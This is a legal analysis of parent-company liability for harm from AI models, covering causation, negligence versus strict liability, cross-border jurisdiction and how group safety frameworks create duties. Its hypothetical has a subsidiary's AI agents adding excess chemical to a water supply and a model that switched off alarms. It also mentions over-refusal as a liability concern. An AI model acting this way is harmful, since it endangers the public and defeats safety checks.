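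This is mathematically wrong. The 80% already assumes that the test caught the fault, so multiplying gives the chance of both. Five steps with a 51% chance each would all pass if judged separately, although the chance of all five is about 3.5%. But if courts multiply, a claimant with strong evidence on every step could lose just because the claim has several steps, since four steps at 80% each give only 41%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. Judges mostly avoid it by not putting numbers on their findings, and no English appeal appears to have settled it for a case like this one.

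Holdings would argue that causation is a single question, whether the residents would have avoided the illness, and that the answer is "probably not". That argument is respectable, particularly if both sides' experts agree on the figures. The courts' usual practice favours the residents, but they would be unwise to rely on it alone when they might be able to change the figures.

#### What Holdings would have done

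The 80% is an estimate of Holdings' own behaviour, and the law limits how far a defendant can avoid liability by arguing that it would have behaved badly anyway. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to come to a child who was struggling to breathe. She said her absence made no difference because she would not have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that the family could still win by proving that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube. The family failed to prove this because a respected expert supported her decision.

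The residents can use the same argument. If no reasonable company would have released the model after seeing the failed test, Holdings cannot rely on the 20% chance that it would have released the model anyway. The second step is then treated as certain, and the total rises from 48% to 60%. If reasonable companies might have disagreed, perhaps because the fault looked minor, the 20% chance still counts and the total remains 48%.

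#### Running the test after the accident

The 60% figure may also change at trial. A patient's treatment can't be rerun with a better doctor, but if Lab has kept the model, an expert can run the missing test on it. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce envisages such experiments in its statement, including simulations that compare different safeguards. If the test catches the fault in 95 runs out of 100, the chance of both steps is 76% and the residents succeed on either method, but if it catches the fault in only 5, they fail on both.

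Lab may have deleted the model or kept poor records. According to A&O Shearman, if a defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty, a court can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. It would be simpler to apply this to Holdings if Holdings had deleted the evidence itself. If only Lab was at fault, Holdings would object to being held responsible for its subsidiary's poor record-keeping.

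The fire brigade that switched off the sprinklers had to prove that the building would have burned down anyway, which it could not do. If Holdings made Lab abandon a test that Lab used to run, Holdings might similarly have to prove that the residents would have fallen ill anyway. The conjunction problem would remain. Holdings would just succeed, with 52%, if the probabilities were multiplied, but would fail if they were taken separately, because it could show neither that the test would probably have missed the fault nor that the release would probably have gone ahead.

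#### Why the residents cannot claim 48% of their losses

The residents would presumably get all of their damages or none, though giving them 48% might seem fairer. English courts make similar proportional awards for certain financial losses, such as the lost chance of a better deal after a solicitor's bad advice, but have refused to do so in medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis cut a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, and he recovered nothing for the lost chance.

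In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords relaxed the causation rule for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos, because science could not show whose dust had caused the cancer. The workers only had to show that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce's statement mentions this as a possible answer where proving causation is systematically impossible. It is unlikely to help the residents much, because later judges have kept the exception narrow and an experiment might settle causation in their case. The final statement also discusses "material contribution", as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes. This helps when several causes add up to one injury, for example if two companies' agents had each added some of the excess chemical.

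Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks that people injured by AI will often fail to prove causation. They may prove that a developer should have tested more, but models are so opaque that claimants cannot prove more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the rules in such cases. In one decision, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. English courts have not gone so far, so Weil's objection is probably stronger in England.

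### Whether negligence suits catastrophic risk

Weil argues more broadly that frontier developers should be strictly liable for harm their models cause, however careful the developers were. To find a developer negligent, a court must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil says there is no such precaution when a model does something dangerous that nobody knows how to predict or prevent.

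Ramakrishnan disagrees and defends negligence, with reservations. Releasing a model despite a large risk that nobody can control may itself be careless. The article cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman in the road who was hit by a cricket ball. Lord Reid said there that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Developers also have trouble claiming that all harms are unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against accepting that they can accurately predict their models' benefits but cannot predict the harms.

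Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that strict liability would discourage useful model behavior. A model that teaches programming unusually well will teach some people who use the skill to steal, and a medical chatbot will sometimes suggest a sensible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. A developer that had to pay for every such harm would make its models refuse too many requests. Negligence also covers harm from models that a company uses only internally or fails to protect from theft, while product liability may not.

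#### Harm too large to pay for

The most serious difficulty is that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show the risk multiplied by the most the developer could lose, $5 billion, and by the full $200 billion of harm.

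| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money adds the cost of each programme to its own expected loss. The totals are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else.

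Negligence can do better because a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable. If courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and avoid liability, which is cheaper than $60 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. Even if courts insist on that programme, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and accept a 1% chance of losing everything than to spend $200 million.

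A parent's liability could matter most here. If Holdings owned more than $200 billion and had to pay all the damages, the expected loss under the basic programme would rise from $50 million to $2 billion. The comprehensive programme would then be the cheapest choice under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts required that programme. But the victims would first have to prove everything the residents have to prove against Holdings, and few parents could pay for the worst disasters.

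Some proposals would therefore replace negligence with strict liability for catastrophes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. It describes developers as the companies that "train or control" these models, which might include a parent like Holdings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. According to the paper, brokers expect existing insurance to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, but not catastrophes. "Exclusive" presumably means that only the developer would pay, in which case the residents could not sue Holdings.

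Nuclear power offers a precedent. Since 1957, American law has capped the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a test that reveals a danger gives a future claimant evidence that the company knew about it. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that whether anyone can foresee harm from an AI system depends largely on how diligently its creators investigate, and that the law now discourages them from investigating. It proposes judging each company by how responsibly it acted on what it knew about the system's tendencies. A company that had deliberately learned very little might do well under that standard, unless courts also asked what it should have found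 out.

Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule solves this, but suggests extra penalties for developers that cause harm they had failed to investigate, and personal liability for directors who never hired independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators must be able to check for dangers before anyone is hurt, and warns that a developer already facing ruin over one disaster has little more to lose and might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

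## American parent companies: which court and which law

Alphabet, the OpenAI Foundation, SpaceX and Meta are all American. The villagers in *Vedanta* could sue a UK parent in its home courts, but someone who falls ill in England because of an American group's AI system faces two extra problems: whether an English court has jurisdiction over the parent, and which country's law determines whether the parent owed a duty of care.

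Suppose Holdings is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. Lab is still an English company in London, and the residents still drank the water in England.

### Suing Holdings in England

An English court normally gains jurisdiction over a defendant when the claimant serves the claim on that defendant. If Holdings has its own office in England, the residents can serve the claim there without a judge's permission, even if the office only sells advertising. They cannot normally serve Holdings at Lab's office. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), which concerned the same asbestos group as *Chandler*, the Court of Appeal held that Cape was not present in the United States merely because it had a subsidiary there.

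If Holdings has no English office, the residents need permission to serve it in America, and their claim must fit one of the categories in the court rules, called gateways. One gateway covers torts that cause damage in England, wherever the defendant acted, and the residents should easily satisfy it because they fell ill in England. Another is the "necessary or proper party" rule. In *Vedanta*, the claimants used it to add a foreign subsidiary to their claim against its English parent. The residents can also use it to add Holdings, a foreign parent, to their claim against its English subsidiary, Lab.

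The residents must also show a real issue to be tried against Holdings, so Holdings can dispute its duty of care at the start of the case, as Vedanta and Shell did.

Even then, England must be the right place for the case. The test comes from *Spiliada v Cansulex*, a House of Lords decision from the 1980s, and the Court of Appeal restated it in *Dhan Kumar Limbu & Ors v Dyson Technology Limited & Ors* (2024). The judge looks for the most suitable court, considering where the parties and witnesses are, where the events happened, which law applies and whether two courts might reach inconsistent decisions. If the residents served Holdings at an English office, Holdings must show that California is clearly better. If the residents needed permission to serve Holdings abroad, they must show that England is clearly the right place. An English court will still keep a case that belongs elsewhere if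 there is a real risk that the claimants could not get justice there.

The residents should pass this test. They, their doctors, the water plant and Lab are all in England. Holdings would point to its engineers and documents in San Francisco, but engineers can give evidence by video. If the claim against Lab goes ahead in London, sending the claim against Holdings to California would mean two courts deciding whether the same model caused the same illness. Lab's contract with the water company may require disputes to go to California, but the residents never signed it.

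If the claimants won in London, they would still need an American court to enforce the award against money that Holdings keeps in America. Most American states will enforce a foreign court's award of compensation, but an American judge would first check whether Holdings had enough connection with England for the English court to have power over it.

### Limbu v Dyson

The *Limbu* case was about group policies. Twenty-four migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh sued two English Dyson companies and a Malaysian one. They had made parts for Dyson products at factories in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, run by ATA, a supplier outside the Dyson group. The workers alleged that ATA took their passports, forced them to work beyond their 12-hour shifts and housed them in overcrowded, unsanitary buildings. One of them, Mr Limbu, said that the Malaysian police arrested and assaulted him for giving evidence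 to a labour rights campaigner.

The English companies had issued a code of conduct that banned forced labour, a modern slavery statement, a policy on recruiting migrant workers and a standard for their accommodation. The workers said these policies contained systemic errors and Dyson had failed to enforce them. They relied on routes 2, 3 and 4. No judge had to rule on whether those routes were arguable, because Dyson accepted during the dispute over jurisdiction that the claims had a real prospect of success.

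Before Brexit, EU rules stopped English courts from refusing to hear claims against UK companies on the ground that another country's courts were more suitable. English courts can now do so again, as Debevoise (2023) told its clients after the High Court sent the workers' claims to Malaysia. The judge thought Malaysia was the case's "centre of gravity" because the workers had suffered the abuse there.

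The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision in December 2024. Lord Justice Popplewell said the judge had looked at only part of the case. The workers' main complaint was about the English companies, which had made the policies in England. Their managers there had allegedly failed to make sure the policies were carried out, and the campaigner had also sent his complaints to England. Overall, the centre of gravity favoured England or was at most neutral. Most of the relevant documents would probably be in England too.

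Dyson had moved its head office to Singapore in late 2019, but this made little difference because at least 3,500 people still worked at its English site, including most of the senior managers and a team responsible for writing and enforcing the supply chain policies. Dyson also argued that its Malaysian company had set and enforced the standards for the region, but the policy documents came from the English companies, which had relied on those same policies when they sued the broadcasters of a Channel 4 programme for libel in London.

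The workers' lack of money mattered at least as much as the policies. They could not afford to sue in Malaysia, so Dyson promised to pay some of their expenses there, and the High Court judge put the remaining shortfall at £328. Lord Justice Popplewell thought the promises were unsatisfactory because the workers would have had to justify their spending to the companies they were suing, and because the promises did not cover unforeseen costs. He said the workers' lack of funds pointed "overwhelmingly" to England.

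English courts might again send such a case abroad if the claimants could afford to sue there and the English company had played a smaller part. EAPIL Blog's *Limbu v Dyson* (2025) raises this question in its title.

The UK Supreme Court refused to hear Dyson's appeal, according to Leigh Day, which represented the workers. In January 2026 a judge planned a trial for April 2027 using six workers' cases (Leigh Day, 2026). The parties settled the following month, and Dyson did not admit liability (Leigh Day, *Dhan Kumar Limbu and others v Dyson Technology Limited*, 2026). One of the workers had died (Free Malaysia Today, *Dyson settles Malaysian workers’ UK lawsuit*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *English courts take jurisdiction over Malaysian forced labour allegations* had said that no English authority establishes a duty of care for what a supplier does, and that a trial could settle the point. A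 trial might also have tested the routes to a duty of care that rely on faulty policies and public claims.

### A safety policy written in London

*Limbu* would be most useful to people injured outside England. Suppose Lab's safety team writes the framework in London and the accident happens at a water plant in Malaysia. The people who fall ill there can serve Lab in England without the court's permission, and Lab would have to show that Malaysia was clearly the better place to hear the case. The safety team, its drafts and Lab's test results would all be in London, so the fact that everyone fell ill in Malaysia would not by itself make Malaysia the better place.

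The ruling is less help against an American parent, because Dyson's main defendants were English companies and Holdings is based in California. If the London authors work for Lab, their work is evidence of Lab's conduct, and Holdings can say that its own part was minor. If they work for Holdings, the claimants can point to Holdings' own conduct in England. Which company employs Google DeepMind's London staff also matters for the damage gateway, which covers harm abroad that results from something the defendant did in England.

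The claimants' argument about money would also be weaker. Holdings would want the case heard in California, where lawyers often take injury claims in return for a share of the damages. Claimants who could find such a lawyer could not argue, as the Dyson workers did, that a lack of money kept them from suing in the foreign court.

For the English residents, it hardly matters where Holdings writes its framework, because they would have fallen ill in England either way. Writing it in San Francisco would, however, put more of the evidence there.

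### Why harm in England usually brings English law

A court can hear a case and apply another country's law to it. Malaysian law governed the Dyson workers' claims, and Brazilian law governed the claims against BHP.

The rules come from an EU regulation known as Rome II, which the UK kept after Brexit. Generally, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. The residents fell ill in England, so English law would normally determine whether Holdings owed them a duty of care. English law would usually also apply under a separate rule for defective products, because the residents live in England and Lab sold its product there.

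There are exceptions. If the claimant and the defendant are based in the same place, that place's law usually applies, so a Californian tourist who drank the same water might have to sue Holdings under Californian law. A court can apply another country's law if the case is clearly much more closely connected with that country. For environmental damage, claimants may choose the law of the place where the event causing the damage happened. The residents could try to choose Californian law this way if Holdings decided in San Francisco to release the model, but contaminated tap water may not count as environmental damage.

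Californian law could matter even when English law governs the claim. Under Rome II, judges must take account of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. If Holdings ignored a framework that Senate Bill 53 required it to follow, an English judge could consider this when deciding whether Holdings had been careless, but the failure would not settle whether Holdings owed a duty of care.

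The residents might prefer an American court, where a jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but the court might send their case abroad. In *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), the estates of several Scottish passengers killed in a small plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturers of the plane and its propeller in the United States. The US Supreme Court held that the trial judge could send the case to Scotland, even though Scottish law was less favourable to the claimants. It said that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. American law on parent companies therefore matters mainly to people injured in America.

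### Bestfoods and ordinary parental oversight

The leading American case, *United States v Bestfoods* (1998), is about pollution at a Michigan chemical plant. The federal clean-up law makes whoever operates a polluting site pay to clean it up. The government sought the clean-up costs from the parent of a company that had once owned the plant.

The US Supreme Court held that the parent was liable as an operator only if it had operated the plant itself, not if it had only run the subsidiary. For people who work only for the parent, the Court's test is whether their actions at the site were "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight" (quoted in Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*). Mondaq (2001) lists setting policies among the standard business practices that do not make a parent liable.

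The Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998) welcomed the decision as confirming that polluters should pay, while commentators for businesses liked what they saw as a return to respecting the legal separation between companies. The law article *United States v. Bestfoods* criticized the Court for not saying which activities amount to operating a plant.

The later history of the case suggests that a parent can take quite a close interest in a subsidiary without becoming liable. The trial court had to reconsider the role of the parent's environmental director, who had said he wanted to "keep his finger on environmental problems" at the plant. According to *US v Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003), the court decided that he had only set overall policies and had no control over waste disposal. He had not even been copied on letters to regulators about spills.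 The paper adds that at least three other courts had rejected similar claims, including one in which the parent's safety director had inspected the site.

In *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs did not accept that general policies can never create a duty of care, whereas *Bestfoods* treats them as a normal part of being a parent company. The decisions do not directly conflict, because *Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute and leaves negligence to the states, but state courts have borrowed its reasoning.

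### Direct participation in the subsidiary's work

In March 1995, a fire killed Michael Forsythe and Gary Szabla, mechanics at a refinery near Chicago, during their lunch break. Other employees had tried to replace a valve without first making sure the pipe was safe to open. The mechanics' widows said those employees were not qualified for the job. They sued the refinery's parent, Clark USA, over a "survival mode" budget meant to rebuild the parent's cash reserve to $200 million, and said the parent should have known the cuts would have to come from maintenance, training and safety.

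The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Forsythe v Clark USA* (2007) that a parent can be liable as a "direct participant". The claimant must show that the parent specifically directed or authorised how the subsidiary carried out an activity, and that injury was foreseeable. The claimant must also show that the parent went beyond the control that ordinarily comes with ownership and overrode the subsidiary's judgment.

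Setting a tight budget does not by itself give a parent company a duty to its subsidiary's workers. The court drew on a Californian case in which a parent had allegedly denied its subsidiary the money to repair rubbish trucks. The Californian judges held that mismanaging the budget did not create such a duty.

The Illinois case was difficult because Paul Melnuk was both the parent's president and the refinery company's chief executive. Under *Bestfoods*, a court presumes that someone with two such jobs is wearing the subsidiary's "hat" when acting for the subsidiary, which is close to the English approach in *Thompson*. But Melnuk had written a memo about the cuts on the parent's letterhead, and there was evidence that he knew they were making the refinery less safe. The judges left for trial the question of which company he had been acting for, so *Forsythe* is another ruling that a claim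 could go forward. A later claim of this kind failed in *Linsner v. Exelon Corporation*, decided by the Appellate Court of Illinois.

### Negligent undertaking

American law has another rule that is closer to assumption of responsibility. It appears in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. The rule applies when one person undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third. In the worked example, Holdings checks models for Lab, and the residents are the people who need protection. If Holdings does the work carelessly, it is liable for their physical injuries if any one of these conditions is met:

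- (a) Holdings' carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- (b) Holdings had undertaken to perform a duty that Lab owed to the residents.
- (c) The harm happened because Lab or the residents relied on Holdings.

Condition (a) resembles the comparison in *Tindall*, because a useless audit does not increase the risk if Lab would have been just as careless without it. Condition (b) goes further than any English decision about a parent company. If Lab had a duty to test its model and Holdings took over the testing, the residents need not show that anyone relied on Holdings or that its involvement increased the risk. Some American courts limit condition (b) by asking whether the defendant replaced the other company's safety work or only added to it.

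#### A parent that vouched for a product

The closest American parallel to holding out comes from the litigation over silicone breast implants. Bristol-Myers Squibb owned an implant manufacturer but never made or sold implants itself. It put its name and logo in the packaging, audited the factory once or twice a year, funded tests and issued press releases about the implants' safety. In one release, it said that tests under way would "confirm the well-established safety profile" of one kind of implant.

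In *In re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1995), Judge Pointer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama refused Bristol's request to dismiss the claims before trial. He held that, by testing the implants and making public statements about their safety, Bristol could have taken on a duty to users who might rely on those tests and statements. He was deciding only whether a jury could find Bristol liable. Bristol had actually done tests and audits, so the ruling does not show that falsely claiming to supervise would be enough to create a duty.

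#### Dow Chemical's safety research

On the same day, Judge Pointer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama ruled on another manufacturer, Dow Corning, in *In Re Silicone Gel Prod. Liability Litigation* (1995). Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of the manufacturer. He confirmed the judgment in Corning's favour but set aside the one in favour of Dow Chemical, which had tested silicone for Dow Corning. Since the two owners held equal shares, the rulings differed because of what each had done.

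A Nevada jury then held Dow Chemical liable. Charlotte Mahlum had received Dow Corning implants in 1985, and one ruptured in 1993. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy before the trial, which left Dow Chemical as the only defendant. The jury awarded Mahlum and her husband about $4.15 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

The Nevada Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum* (1998) upheld the compensation on the ground of negligent undertaking, but rejected the fraud claims and cancelled the punitive damages. Dow Corning had no toxicology laboratory of its own until 1968, six years after it began selling implants, and it relied heavily on Dow Chemical's scientists. Dow Chemical's head toxicologist designed tests, interpreted the results and advised on what to do next. By 1956 the company knew that a silicone fluid equivalent to the one later used in Mahlum's implants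 could spread through an animal's body and reach the brain. The court found enough evidence for both condition (b) and condition (c). (In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that silicone implants cause the kind of disease Mahlum described, so the case is a better guide to the law than to the medicine.)

Dow Chemical had won a very similar case the year before. *In Re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1997) concerned jaw implants that Dow Corning had also made with silicone. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the claims should not go to trial. Dow Chemical had run about a dozen limited toxicology tests on various silicones, but none was meant to determine whether a compound was safe to implant. The court said that section 324A requires the defendant to have undertaken the specific task that the claimants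 accuse it of doing badly. It cited cases that required an undertaking about the very product that caused the injury.

The Nevada judges rejected that requirement. They thought it was enough that Dow Chemical should have recognised that its work was necessary to protect people who would have silicone in their bodies, even if it was not thinking about breast implants. In *Artiglio v Corning* (1998), another breast implant case, the California Supreme Court was closer to the Eighth Circuit. It accepted the negligent undertaking rule but held that Dow Chemical could not have foreseen the risk to the claimants when it did its research.

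Some of the difference comes from the evidence. The jaw implant claimants had chosen not to ask for more time to collect documents, while Mahlum had a four-week trial. But the Nevada court also took a broad view of the parent's duty. It said that Dow Chemical should have used its influence to stop Dow Corning from selling the implants, or withdrawn permission to use the Dow name. Dow Chemical asked the Nevada Supreme Court to reconsider, objecting that this was a new tort for parent companies. The objection has some force, because a duty to use one's influence over a subsidiary is hard to separate from a duty that comes with owning it.

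The disagreement might matter less for AI. If Holdings published general research on language models five years ago, the Californian and federal decisions suggest that it owes no duty of care to people injured by a later model. If it tested the model that Lab released, it undertook a specific task even on the stricter view, though only for the risks it tested.

### Holdings and Lab in both countries

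| What Holdings does | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a sound framework and nothing more | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| Prescribes a faulty test, which Lab runs as written | Arguable, but no court has decided it | Depends on whether the test counts as a general policy or a specific direction |
| Audits Lab's testing carelessly | Should reach trial, but *Tindall* is an obstacle | Normal oversight under *Bestfoods*; possibly liable under section 324A |
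| Has its own committee decide on each release | Good prospects on route 1 | Good prospects where courts follow *Forsythe* |
| Falsely claims to check every model | Possible on route 4, but untested | Doubtful unless it did some checking or someone relied on the claim |

English and American law probably differ most on the faulty test. An English judge would ask whether the error lay in the framework and whether Lab followed the framework as a matter of course. An American judge would first have to decide whether the instruction was a general policy or specific direction of how Lab does its work. "Test every model for severe risks" is a general policy. Holdings' order to ask 500 written questions looks more like specific direction, though Holdings would reply that it sent the same order to every company in the group, as parents normally do with policies. A detailed framework is therefore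 riskier for the parent than a vague one in America too, because a general policy gives it a clearer defence.

If Holdings' audit was careless, the residents might do better under American law. In England they would have to show that Holdings made things worse or assumed responsibility for their safety. Under section 324A it could be enough that Lab left its testing to Holdings' auditors, as Dow Corning once left toxicology to Dow Chemical. If Lab kept its own testers and the auditors only gave a second opinion, condition (b) would be much harder to meet, and Holdings would cite *Bestfoods* to argue that it was monitoring an investment.

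A case based on a parent's false claim to supervise would be difficult in both countries. American courts disagree about whether a promise counts as an undertaking if the company never starts the work. The wording of condition (c) is also a problem. If the water company skipped its own trial because it believed Holdings' statement, that reliance does not obviously count, because the water company was neither Lab nor one of the residents. The residents would have to argue that Holdings had offered its checks as a service to Lab's customers, so that the water company takes Lab's place in the rule.

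## Whether companies can avoid the duty by promising or supervising less

Holdings could respond to the risk of these claims by changing what it writes or what it does. Its lawyers may well suggest rewriting its documents first, because that is much cheaper than reorganising the company.

### Disclaimers

If Holdings added the sentence "This framework is not legally binding," it would make almost no difference on routes 1 to 3. The residents are complaining about a test that Holdings designed or a release that its staff approved, and the disclaimer changes neither fact. They never claimed to have a contract with Holdings. According to Clifford Chance's *Risk without borders*, a guide for company lawyers, formal statements of a subsidiary's autonomy carry "limited weight" if the evidence suggests that the parent was directing the activity. BHP lost even though it had classed Samarco as an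 "Independent Joint Venture". A developer covered by California's Senate Bill 53 could not truthfully add the sentence, because the law obliges it to comply with its framework.

A disclaimer matters more on route 4, where the residents may have only Holdings' published words to rely on. They can't ask a judge to read the sentence about the safety team and ignore the disclaimer that follows it. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* avoided liability because of its disclaimer.

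That case was about financial loss, however, and the residents are ill. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar rule for notices to consumers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a case about a surveyor who failed to check whether a chimney was properly supported, the House of Lords held that defendants cannot avoid the 1977 Act by arguing that a disclaimer stopped a duty from arising. The court has to ask whether there would have been a duty without the notice.

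Holdings would therefore gain little by writing "Our safety team reviews every model, but we accept no responsibility for injuries." It would do better to write "Our safety team reads the summaries that Lab sends it and does not test models itself." If that is true, the residents cannot hold Holdings to more than the smaller role it described.

If Holdings writes a sentence such as "Customers must not rely on our reviews", the residents will call it an attempt to exclude liability, while Holdings will call it a warning that made it unreasonable for the water company to skip its own trial. Holdings seems to have the better argument if the residents' whole case depends on the water company having read the framework.

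### A right to change the framework

Developers expect to revise their frameworks, and some reserve the right to relax them. When OpenAI announced its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company's right to withdraw a promise doesn't affect the promise until the company uses that right. If Holdings' framework said on 1 May that its team reviewed every model, and Lab released a model that day without a review, it hardly matters that Holdings could have deleted that statement in April.

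The right does make it less reasonable to rely on an old version. If the water company read the framework in 2024 and never looked at it again, Holdings can fairly say it warned readers to expect changes.

OpenAI's sentence also makes its promise conditional, so OpenAI has undertaken less than a company that promises to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals do. But OpenAI added that it would first confirm the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. If it relaxed a safeguard without acknowledging it, a claimant could argue that it had broken even the conditional promise.

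### Broad principles instead of detailed rules

Clifford Chance considers prescriptive group policies riskier for a parent than high-level principles, and suggests that companies consider when to use each. A vague policy does reduce the risk on route 2.

Somebody still has to turn the principle into a decision. Even the unnamed "governance function" in Google's framework must consist of people who work for a particular company. If Holdings' framework requires only "adequate testing", Lab's engineers may call Holdings every week to ask what that means. By answering, Holdings would be helping to manage the testing, and the residents could rely on route 1.

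General statements can lead to claims too. BSR reported in 2019 that claimants in several Canadian lawsuits were relying on parent companies' group-wide statements, such as a commitment to respect human rights. They argued that a parent that makes such a statement must take adequate steps against foreseeable harm, such as ensuring that a subsidiary's security guards are properly trained. This argument would be difficult to make in England if it relied only on the published words, because in *Calvert* even a specific policy on problem gambling did not create a duty to every problem gambler.

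### Publishing in the subsidiary's name

If Lab publishes the framework and Holdings stays silent, route 4 largely disappears, but the other routes remain. For example, if Holdings' staff write the 500 questions and Lab puts its own logo on the document, the faulty test still came from Holdings, and the drafts and emails would show this at disclosure.

The position is less clear if Lab's framework says that "Holdings' safety team reviews every release", because Lord Briggs was discussing what a parent says about itself. If Holdings' directors approved the text, a court might well treat the claim as Holdings' own. If they never saw it, the residents would struggle to show that Holdings had undertaken anything, although they could ask why nobody at Holdings had read its subsidiary's safety framework.

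### Withdrawing supervision

Of these measures, actually supervising less should protect Holdings best on routes 1 and 3. If it disbands its release committee, stops its audits and leaves the decisions to Lab, the residents will have no intervention to prove. Unilever won partly because its Kenyan managers had made their own plans.

The withdrawal has to be genuine, though. Abolishing the committee would not help much if its former chair still phoned Lab's chief executive before every release. Holdings must also deal with the test and public statements it leaves in place. If Lab goes on using Holdings' faulty test, a claimant can still use route 2. If Holdings still says on its website that it checks every model, that statement is now false, and Holdings has created a claim on route 4 while trying to avoid one on route 3.

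Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta* therefore advises parents to choose deliberately between limited intervention and stronger oversight, and to apply that choice consistently across the group. It also warns them not to claim more control than they have.

### What happens when a framework is weakened

Holdings can probably end a duty of care for the future, but not in a way that leaves people who rely on it in danger, just as a neighbour who has agreed to look after a child may change her mind but can't leave while the child is in the bath.

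A company that takes a precaution voluntarily can be liable if it fails to keep it up and someone who relied on it is hurt. In *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway* (1922), the company normally locked a gate at a level crossing when a train was coming. One day nobody locked it. A man who knew about the practice took the unlocked gate as a sign that the line was clear, and a train hit him. The company had never been obliged to lock the gate, but it was liable because it should have realised that people would draw that conclusion. The judge thought it could have protected itself by giving notice. An American appeals court took a similar view in *Erie Railroad v Stewart* (1930), where a crossing watchman gave no warning.

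Holdings should therefore tell Lab and its customers that the reviews are ending, and give them time to arrange their own. Lab might need six months to hire testers, so if Holdings disbands its team on a Friday and Lab releases a model the following Monday, Lab may have had no real chance to replace the reviews.

Holdings runs less legal risk by withdrawing suddenly if nobody was relying on it. The police in *Tindall* were not liable for leaving and taking their sign with them. On route 4, however, the residents might not need to prove reliance. Holdings' best defence would then be that a second public statement can end a responsibility it took on through the first. That seems right, provided the second statement is as easy to find as the first, but no English court has decided the point.

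#### Models already released

Suppose Holdings' committee carelessly approves a model in March, Holdings withdraws its framework in June, and the residents fall ill in September. The withdrawal does not help Holdings, because the breach was the careless decision in March, and the damage can come later than the breach.

The residents might complain instead that Holdings should have noticed the problem in July or August. This complaint is much weaker if Holdings had promised to monitor released models and ended that promise with proper notice. It would be stronger if Holdings had stopped monitoring without telling anyone after learning in May that the model switched off alarms, because the people affected could not have protected themselves against a fault that only Holdings knew about.

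#### The old framework as evidence

Withdrawing a framework doesn't stop a claimant from using it in court. Suppose version 1 required four weeks of tests on agents and version 2 requires two. The residents can use version 1 to show that Holdings once thought four weeks were necessary, and then ask what changed.

Holdings' reason for the revision could help either side. If it had found a test that caught the same faults in half the time, the revision was sensible. If an executive had written in an email that a rival was about to release its own model, that email would help the residents. A developer covered by Senate Bill 53 must publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so claimants could compare the published explanation with internal records.

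OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, removed persuasion from the severe risks that its framework tracks, and the company said it would deal with persuasion through other policies. Someone injured by a manipulative model could cite the older version as proof that OpenAI had recognised the danger. The change would not prove carelessness, because a company may handle a risk just as well under a different policy.

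The judges in *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869) did not accept that a railway had been careless before an accident just because it adopted a safer practice afterwards. This is relevant to companies that worry that strengthening a policy after an accident will look like an admission of fault.

### Whether liability discourages oversight

A general objection to making liability depend on involvement is that a parent that helps its subsidiary with safety runs a much greater risk of being sued than one that takes no interest. Careful parents will therefore withdraw, and their subsidiaries will have more accidents. Clifford Chance calls this the "governance paradox", because regulators and investors want parents to oversee their subsidiaries more closely while the courts give parents a reason not to.

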